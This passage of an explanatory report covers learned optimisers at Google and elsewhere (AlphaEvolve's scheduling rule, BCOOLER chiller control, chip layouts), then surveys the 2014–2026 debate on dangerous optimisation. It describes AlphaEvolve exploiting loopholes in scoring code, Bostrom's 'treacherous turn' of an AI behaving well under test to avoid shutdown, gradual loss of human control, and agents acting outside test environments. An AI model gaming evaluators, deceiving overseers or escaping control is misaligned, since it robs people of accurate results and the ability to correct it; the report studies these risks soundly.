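C has the highest score, so Borg would place the job there unless one of its other objectives outweighed the rule. B has the lowest score because the job would leave it with 48 GB of free memory but only two free cores to use it.

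Google scored candidate rules in a simulator, using records of past jobs and machines. Past records work for this because the jobs people submit depend little on which machines ran the earlier ones. Amazon could replay past demand for much the same reason. Google then tested the chosen rule on recent records that AlphaEvolve had not used, and introduced it across all its data centres.

Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and that measurements after the launch confirmed the simulator's results. The rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google repeated the 0.7% figure in December 2025. If the recovered capacity replaces machines with average power use, it saves about 0.3 TWh a year at Google's 2025 consumption.

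The rule already in production was a reasonable baseline. But Novikov and colleagues give no margin of error and do not explain how they measured a difference as small as 0.7% while the jobs and machines kept changing. Running the old and new rules side by side on similar groups of machines would have been more convincing.

Google also considered deep RL for this task. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's code performed better than deep RL and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy, but they do not publish the scores from that comparison.

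### A shorter circuit description

AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. It edited the circuit's description in Verilog, a hardware design language, to reduce area and power without changing what the circuit does. Google required the new version to pass verification, TPU designers confirmed that it was correct, and the company included it in a forthcoming chip.

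The benefit to that chip was probably small or zero. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that turns Verilog into logic gates had independently found the same improvement. Google DeepMind left this out of its public announcement. The result still shows that a language model can make a correct change to a highly optimised circuit.

### What 2026 added

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean said AlphaEvolve had proposed a "counterintuitive" circuit that Google had built into the chip. In the announcement, Google DeepMind did not report how much area or power this saved, or how engineers checked the circuit. It also reported that AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days instead of months.

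AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that looks for workable generator settings in power grids. The share of the network's answers that met the grid's physical limits rose from 14% to over 88%, so about one in eight may still need correcting. Google DeepMind does not report any use in a control room.

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on 9 July. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that customers write the evaluator and can run it on their own computers. The logistics company FM Logistic reported 10.4% better routing in a warehouse, saving staff over 15,000 km of travel. At the software company JetBrains, engineers still choose the benchmark, review the code and decide whether to release it. InfoQ (2026) called this division of labour the practical answer to engineers'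 questions about AlphaEvolve.

### A rule to read and a controller to watch

The table compares Borg's scheduling rule with the neural networks in BCOOLER, the chiller software that Luo and colleagues tested.

| | Scheduling rule | BCOOLER |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Two shares, c and m | 50 measurements and 12 settings |
| Checks before use | Reading the code, plotting it, replaying past jobs | Prediction error and a few dozen tests of known relationships |
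| Changes after launch | Only when engineers edit it | Daily retraining |
| Limits | Borg offers only machines that can run the job | Constraints on commands and predicted readings |
| Withdrawal | Restore the old rule | Hand control to the ordinary rules |

Engineers can plot the scheduling rule's output for every combination of c and m, as Novikov and colleagues did. Doing the same for BCOOLER with just two values of each input would take more than four quintillion predictions. Engineers can also see from the scheduling rule that it would fail by dividing by zero if a job requested no processor time, and then check that Borg never sends it such a job. A similar fault in a neural network might appear only when the unusual case arises, so operators need monitoring and a fallback controller.

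Some of the difference comes from the task. A bad score wastes computing capacity but cannot put a job on a machine unable to run it, whereas a bad water temperature can affect a whole building. Engineers can also treat a neural network more like ordinary code. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a learned model that Google built into the Borg program, so that it goes through the same testing and gradual release as the rest of Borg. If the model had run on separate servers, Borg would have depended on machines that it manages, and a failure in either could have spread to the other.

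The rule still needs monitoring, even though people can read it. AlphaEvolve fitted it to Google's past jobs, and it accounts only for processors and memory. If the mix of jobs changes, the rule could start to waste capacity while the code still does what its reviewers approved.

### What a reviewer can miss

The published scheduling rule is only seven lines long, but two of its variable names could mislead a reader. "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual" measure the shares the job takes, although their names suggest what is left after it starts. A reviewer who trusted the names would think that the rule prefers machines the job nearly fills, when it prefers those with the most room. Working through an example reveals the mistake.

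A flawed evaluator is harder to notice because the program under review may contain no errors. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, when applied to mathematical problems, sometimes exploited loopholes in evaluators that checked a condition only approximately. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The function −sin²(πx) would pass because it is zero at every whole number, even though it is negative everywhere in between.

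In engineering, a reviewer has to examine the evaluator as carefully as the program, because the evaluator may leave something out, as AlphaChip's proxy cost left out timing. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve reduced "write amplification" in the Spanner database by 20%. This is the amount of data the database writes to storage for each unit of data that users save. Databases of this type can often reduce it by reorganising their files less frequently, but reading data may then take longer or the files may take up more space. Google DeepMind gives no figures for read time or storage space, so readers cannot tell whether either got worse in Spanner.

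Chance can also inflate the best score when AlphaEvolve tries many programs. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 in three weeks. If 6,000 programs were equally good and chance moved each score by about one point, the best would score nearly four points too high. That program would lose its advantage on new data, whereas a chip layout found by luck stays good when the factory makes it. Google's test of the scheduling rule on unused records guards against this problem, provided that engineers do not keep using the test to choose between programs.

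Random tests can miss rare errors. When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the code that runs a language model, Google compared each version with the original on random inputs. If a fault affects one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 1% chance of finding it. Google therefore had experts confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input.

This kind of checking takes time, and AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines at once. If 50 teams each adopted a 300-line change every week, and a reviewer could read 300 lines an hour, reading the changes would take 50 hours a week, not counting the time to check evaluators. Engineers can include simplicity in the score by having a language model grade it, which AlphaEvolve supports, but that grade can also be wrong.

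Chip designers disagree about how long people should keep doing these reviews. At the discussion where Andersen spoke, Silvian Goldenberg of Microsoft said that engineers must stay in control until a design goes to the factory. Alex Starr of AMD expected groups of AI agents to take over the checks people now make, so that nobody relies on a single model. The agents could still miss the same errors, especially if they were trained on similar data. For many circuit changes, engineers can use a stronger check, in which conventional software proves that the old and new versions give the same output for every input. The proof does not require anyone to understand the new circuit, but it covers only function, so engineers still have to measure speed and power.

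## The argument over what these systems show about dangerous optimisation, 2014 to 2026

No published account describes a disaster caused by the learned controllers, placers and schedulers covered so far. Writers on AI risk worry about far more capable optimisers, which might pursue a goal in ways that people did not want and could not stop. They disagree about whether experience with today's systems is relevant to that worry. Some expect ordinary engineering to keep working as optimisers improve. Others think today's systems are safe mainly because they are weak, or that the danger comes from many systems together rather than any single one. Most of these writers do not discuss cooling plants or chip layouts, so applying their arguments to those systems takes some interpretation.

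### Bounded tasks and ordinary controls

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that stronger optimisation can make a system less dangerous when its task is bounded, contrary to a common assumption. Drexler wrote that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that did not make it faster. Similarly, a program optimised to translate text on a small computing budget will not also learn to plan routes, because the extra ability would use computation without improving its translations.

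Drexler's argument requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalises the system for the resources it uses and for its effects outside the task. Under those conditions, he thought engineers could control a neural network without understanding its internals, by deciding what information it receives, what it remembers between tasks and how much computing power it gets. He expected advanced AI to consist of many bounded services, some of which would develop new ones, with no need for a single general agent. He warned of misuse, addictive products and unexpected behaviour from combinations of components, and said his measures would reduce the problem of controlling general agents but not solve it.

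Cooling software easily meets the first condition. BCOOLER, the chiller software tested in two commercial buildings, minimised one plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes. It met the second condition less well because its reward did not penalise extra work by fans elsewhere in the building. AlphaChip's proxy cost likewise did not penalise late signals.

Drexler's point about unused abilities has held up less well. AlphaEvolve, Google's program-improving system, does narrow jobs with general language models that cover thousands of other subjects. Looking back after four years, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his picture of how AI is developed still fitted quite well. AlphaEvolve fits both observations. A very broad model wrote the scheduling rule for Google's data centres, but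 the rule Google deployed is a seven-line formula.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect large effects, but over decades, because organisations have to change how they work. They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They prefer controls familiar from other industries: monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that stop a system when it goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs. Google's 2018 cooling system had monitoring and a fail-safe, and BCOOLER's list of twelve permitted settings is an example of least privilege.

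Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to do well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with vital ones, so crude misreadings of a goal should show up early. O’Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, would follow the usual patterns. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, sets out the downsides of such intervention and proposes ways to make society more resilient without it.

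The blogger oliviahelens objected in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technology. The objection is logically sound. Learned cooling control has spread slowly for a decade, and it would probably have done so whether or not much stronger systems eventually behave differently.

### Why a good record might not carry over

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a good safety record could mislead people. In his story, AI systems drive trains, cars and military drones, with occasional accidents. As the systems get smarter they have fewer accidents, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, get excellent results and release it, with fatal consequences. Bostrom calls this reversal a "treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent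 Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*.

A system could behave well while it is weak to avoid being shut down, then stop once people can no longer shut it down. The same change could also happen without early deception. For example, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might at first be able to do so only by being helpful. If it later became able to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain, doing so would achieve the stated goal more fully.

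Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of AI development, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers have to develop their safety methods on AI too weak to overpower people, then rely on those methods with AI that could, with no second attempt if they fail. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the book's website, they add that developers cannot keep an AI docile just by wanting it to be. They say that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent, and that companies want agents because their customers do.

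A short calculation shows what a good record can and cannot tell an operator. If c is the chance that a faulty system would still produce a clean record, and a sound system always produces one, then:

**P(fault, given a clean record) = P(fault) · c / (P(fault) · c + 1 − P(fault))**

An operator might think there is a 20% chance that new software has a serious fault. If a year of testing would reveal an ordinary fault nine times in ten, the chance of missing it, c, is 0.1, and a clean year lowers the operator's estimate to 2.4%. If the fault is of Bostrom's first kind, the software behaves well whenever it is under test, so c is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%.

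This is no reason to suspect BCOOLER of scheming. Its 50 inputs were measurements of water, power and machinery. It received no information about the facility managers and could not represent that it was being tested. Its record is useful evidence about ordinary faults, such as bad sensors and poor predictions, but not about software that models the people supervising it.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. Bostrom's argument implies that trials in minor jobs are not enough, because a treacherous system would behave well in them. The two sides therefore need evidence on whether researchers can detect deception without relying on a system's good behaviour, which a cooling plant cannot provide. Researchers could, for example, plant a deceptive system among honest ones and ask an independent team to find it.

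### Losing control a little at a time

The first half of "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes a gradual failure. Machine learning is good at pursuing things that people can measure. A police force, for instance, can measure reported crimes, and can lower that number without preventing any crimes. As machine learning improves, Christiano argues, easily measured goals will displace the ones people care about, until human reasoning has little influence on where society goes. The second half describes a more abrupt failure, in which systems that have learned to seek influence break down together in a crisis.

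"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives an economic and political reason to expect a slow loss of control. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does the work, that need weakens, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. The owner of one warehouse or the minister of one department might see nothing wrong, because each change on its own saves money.

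On this view, the relevant facts are how many decisions have moved to software, who can still change them, and whether the people affected still have any bargaining power, not whether a single cooling plant is safe.

### The limits or the weakness of the optimiser

By Drexler's argument, the limits explain the good record, while Bostrom's suggests that the optimisers were too weak to cause trouble. The deployed systems had both tight limits and weak optimisers, so their success does not show which explanation is right. BCOOLER, for example, could choose only twelve settings, and its optimiser looked only 15 minutes ahead and considered only about 100,000 combinations, most of them close to the current one.

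Search strength can matter even when the limits stay the same. Suppose a fraction q of the permitted combinations would cause some harm that no constraint covers, and would also look better to the software than all the rest. If the software examines N combinations at random, the chance that it finds at least one of them is:

**1 − (1 − q)ᴺ**

If q is one in a million, a search of 100,000 combinations has about a 10% chance of finding one, and a search of ten million is almost certain to. The same list of constraints could therefore look complete for years and then fail after an upgrade. Real optimisers make the problem worse because they concentrate on the combinations that look best instead of searching at random.

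A stronger search can still only find harms that are available to it. The San Diego team greatly improved simulated annealing, but its worst possible layout would still only have made a slow or unusable chip, because a placer outputs only the positions of blocks. AlphaEvolve outputs programs, which can do far more, and on mathematical problems it sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring code. In these cases the range of permitted outputs seems to have mattered more than the quality of the search, which supports Drexler's position. However, neither the placer nor AlphaEvolve had much scope to work against its supervisors.

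BCOOLER's safe control of twelve settings is poor evidence about the safety of AI systems with open-ended tools. BCOOLER could send a plant only those settings, whereas general-purpose AI agents can write programs and use a wide range of other tools. In 2026 some of these agents acted outside their assigned test environments, as in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident discussed in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

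Engineers could test whether BCOOLER's good record comes mainly from its constraints or from its weak search. In a good simulator of a chiller plant, they could keep the constraints fixed and compare BCOOLER's search with one that considers ten million combinations and another that plans a whole day ahead. Experienced operators would mark the plans they would refuse to run, without knowing which program produced them. If the stronger programs produced no more unacceptable plans than BCOOLER, the constraints would explain most of the good record. Weak search would explain much of it if the number rose sharply. Engineers could also tell the planner when the monitor is off and check whether violations cluster in those hours.

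The opposite experiment keeps the software and widens its limits, as Gamble and Gao said Google would eventually do with its cooling system. Comparing violation and failover rates before and after each widening would show how much protection the narrower limits had provided.

### Writing the limits down

A constraint protects only against problems that someone anticipated. The BCOOLER and UPS teams both had to work out rules that nobody had written down before. They eventually succeeded, which is evidence in favour of ordinary engineering. But they learned the rules largely by seeing the software do things people disliked, which was tolerable because a bad route or an hour of warm water is not catastrophic.

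It is possible to estimate how complete such a list is. Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good devised a formula for the chance that the next thing observed will be of a kind never seen before:

**P(new kind) ≈ f₁ / n**

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a plant has handed control back to its old rules 200 times, and 12 of the causes have occurred only once. The chance that the next handover will have a new cause is then about 12/200, or 6%. If this chance falls towards zero as a plant gains experience, and starts lower at each new site, that would be evidence that people can write down most of the limits. BCOOLER's second site was quicker to prepare than its first, but two sites are too few to show a trend.

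The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. A stronger optimiser will try combinations the old one never reached, and extra controls add new ways for settings to interact. Going from 12 settings to 120 raises the number of pairs from 66 to 7,140. Someone who expects a discontinuity could accept that engineers can list the limits for a chiller plant and still doubt that anyone could do so for a system that acts in the wider world.

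Drexler answered that people often do not need a formal list. Machine translation works even though nobody has exactly defined a good translation. He proposed training models on large amounts of human opinion to predict what people would approve of, then using those models to flag or block another system's plans.

Jim Gao's story of the Iowa operators, who doubted the software's advice until they tried it, shows a difficulty with replacing written limits with an approval model. A model trained on their first reactions would have blocked the savings. It could also make the more serious mistake of approving a harmful plan that looks sensible. To measure both errors, researchers could record whether the model and the operators approve each action beforehand, then ask the operators again once they have seen the results. The model would be a credible substitute if it matched the later judgements,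 especially on plans unlike those it learned from.

### Variables left out of the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

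If an engineer in the cooling-tower example sets the software to minimise chiller power and ignore fan power, it runs the fans at 100%, because colder water always reduces chiller power. The plant then uses 57 kW more than at the best setting. The utility that paid its customers to install towers with a low "approach" made much the same mistake.

The optimiser runs the fans at their maximum because more fan power improves the measured objective. A variable that doesn't affect the objective, such as the colour of the pipes, stays the same. Russell's claim is therefore most worrying for things that an optimiser can use up or trade away, such as water, a worker's effort or electricity that someone else pays for.

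If the engineer caps airflow at 80%, the chiller-only software will run the fans at 80%, and the harm depends on whether that cap was sensible. Even software with a good objective can reach a limit. Older chillers in the same example need tower water of at least 65°F, although the temperature that uses the least power is about 62°F. Lowering the limit to 64°F would save 6.5 kW, the next degree a further 4.3 kW, and the one after that only 1.1 kW. Economists call the saving from loosening a limit by one unit its shadow price. Operators can use shadow prices to see how strongly the software is pushing against each limit, and so which limits most need reliable sensors.

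The evidence from chips is mixed. Timing, which the proxy cost left out, was worst in the best-scoring BlackParrot layout but almost unrelated to the score among good Ariane layouts. Optimisation may drive an omitted variable to an extreme or may leave it to chance, which is consistent with Russell's claim that such variables "often" end up at extremes.

Other writers have questioned how often optimisers choose extreme values. According to *AGI is likely to be cautious*, they are likely to do so only if they know their environment perfectly, which no real system does. But uncertainty makes an optimiser cautious only if somebody builds it to respond that way. BCOOLER was cautious in most of its steps only because its engineers had added a penalty for uncertainty, and they reversed that penalty for its exploratory steps.

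*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is not obviously true when variables need only reach certain plausible values. As its title suggests, though, a modest target can still lead to extreme behaviour. For example, software that must keep a server room at exactly 22°C, with no penalty for using energy, would run every fan and chiller as hard as necessary to remove a deviation of a hundredth of a degree.

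Operators could test Russell's claim by measuring what the objective leaves out. In a building that alternates between two controllers, they could record the power used by the air fans, water consumption, wear on the machines and complaints from occupants, none of which BCOOLER's reward included. In warehouses they could record injuries, though present evidence cannot separate the effect of software from that of the pace managers set. If these measures changed only slightly even as the optimiser improved, engineers could manage the problem by occasionally adding a term to the objective. If the changes grew with every improvement, Russell's warning would apply to ordinary facilities as well as to imagined superintelligences.

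### From advice to control

One popular safeguard is to let software only advise. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that this will not last. Branwen calls software that only answers questions a "tool" and software that acts an "agent", and gives two reasons why agents will win out over tools.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If software does a share p of the work and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

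**1 / (1 − p + p/s)**

If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The better the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Human checking also gets worse with time. When people and computers played chess as teams, the human at first chose most of the moves, then picked among the computer's suggestions, and eventually introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

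The other reason is that an agent can learn by trying something and seeing what happens, while a tool has only the data it is given. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool. On Google's server floor, a model trained on three hours of deliberate experiments outperformed one trained on a week of ordinary records. But a person can run experiments for a tool, as Gao did in his three-week trial of warmer water, so the agent's advantage in experimenting is mostly that it can do so more often and with less effort.

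The essay also quotes a list by Google's Jeff Dean of jobs where learned decisions could replace hand-written rules. The list includes cooling controllers, circuit placement and job scheduling, all of which have since been tested in practice. Learned software took direct control of cooling. It is still disputed whether it places circuits better than older methods. For scheduling, Google reported that a short formula beat deep reinforcement learning. Contrary to Gwern's expectation, not all hard problems have turned into reinforcement-learning problems, although a language model did write the scheduling formula.

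Google's cooling software made the move from tool to agent because its operators found entering settings by hand tiresome and asked for the change. No rival was overtaking Google through better cooling, and a saving of one or two per cent of a site's electricity would rarely decide who wins a market. The case is therefore good evidence that users prefer software that does the work for them, but weak evidence that competition forces the change.

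| Decision | Time for a person to check | Possible cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling settings | Minutes | Wasted energy, warm servers | Software, since 2018 |
| Order of stops on a UPS route | Until the van leaves | Extra miles, late deliveries | Software; drivers must follow it |
| Relieving the next day's overloads on the Dutch grid | Hours | Blackout | Operators, from a list of suggestions |
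| Layout of a block on a Google chip | Days or weeks | An expensive faulty chip | Engineers |

Grid operators have mostly kept the final decision. Gwern allowed for this, writing that regulation, fear of rare disasters and fear of many failures at once could slow or stop the handover of decisions to AI, and all three apply to grids. Drexler expected companies and armies to hand over "tactical" decisions, in which speed is critical, but keep "strategic" ones, in which the stakes are higher and there is time to think. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people lose little by making the final choice themselves. This applies well to a grid's switching plan for the next day, which operators have time to review.

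The UPS case is harder for Drexler to explain. UPS required drivers to follow the software's route, even though they had time to review it before leaving and sometimes knew better. The company gave up the drivers' judgement to get consistent savings. Drivers lost some of their authority, though senior managers kept theirs, as Drexler predicted.

Grid operators may also be cautious because the software is not good enough yet. Learned controllers still fail too often in simulated grids for anyone to let them run a real one. The test will come if an advisory tool gives excellent recommendations for several years. If operators still reject some of its advice for good reasons, and their companies still pay for the time this takes, Gwern will have overestimated the competitive pressure to hand over control. If they approve everything within seconds, the tool will be in control even if it is officially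 advisory. Grid companies could track this by logging how long each approval takes, how often operators change the plan, and how often they catch errors planted as a test. Counting the advisory systems that became direct controllers across many industries, and recording their owners' reasons, would show whether competition had much to do with the change. Some new products are still advisory, including one from Phaidra.

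### Taking decisions back

Nearly all of these systems have an off switch, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument raises the harder question of whether an organisation could still function if it turned many of them off at once.

Suppose a company has 20 systems and a 99% chance of replacing any one of them for a day without serious trouble. If the chances are independent, it has an 82% chance of replacing all 20 at once, and with 50 systems the chance is 61%. In practice the chances are not independent, because the systems share staff. If doing each system's work by hand takes two experienced people and the company employs ten, it can manage without five systems but not six, even though each system would pass its own safety review.

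Skills also fade. A UPS driver hired after 2016 may never have planned a full day's route. North American grid rules partly guard against this by requiring certified people in key real-time jobs, but a certificate is less useful if its holder has not practised recently.

Logistics workers have not lost the bargaining power that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. UPS still needs tens of thousands of drivers, and Amazon still needs people to pick and pack. A fall in their numbers would not by itself confirm the theory, because machines have replaced workers for centuries without taking control away from people in general. Better evidence would be that workers and local managers win fewer changes to a system's objectives or limits than they used to, even when they can show that these do harm.

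Companies could measure their dependence with yearly drills. In each drill, a company could switch off several optimisers together for a day, run the work by hand or with older software, and record the cost, the delays and the number of people needed. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that the cost should stay manageable, because organisations adopt such software slowly and keep fallbacks. If the drill became more expensive every year, or managers began to postpone it because it was too disruptive, that would be evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' view, even if none of the systems had ever broken a limit.
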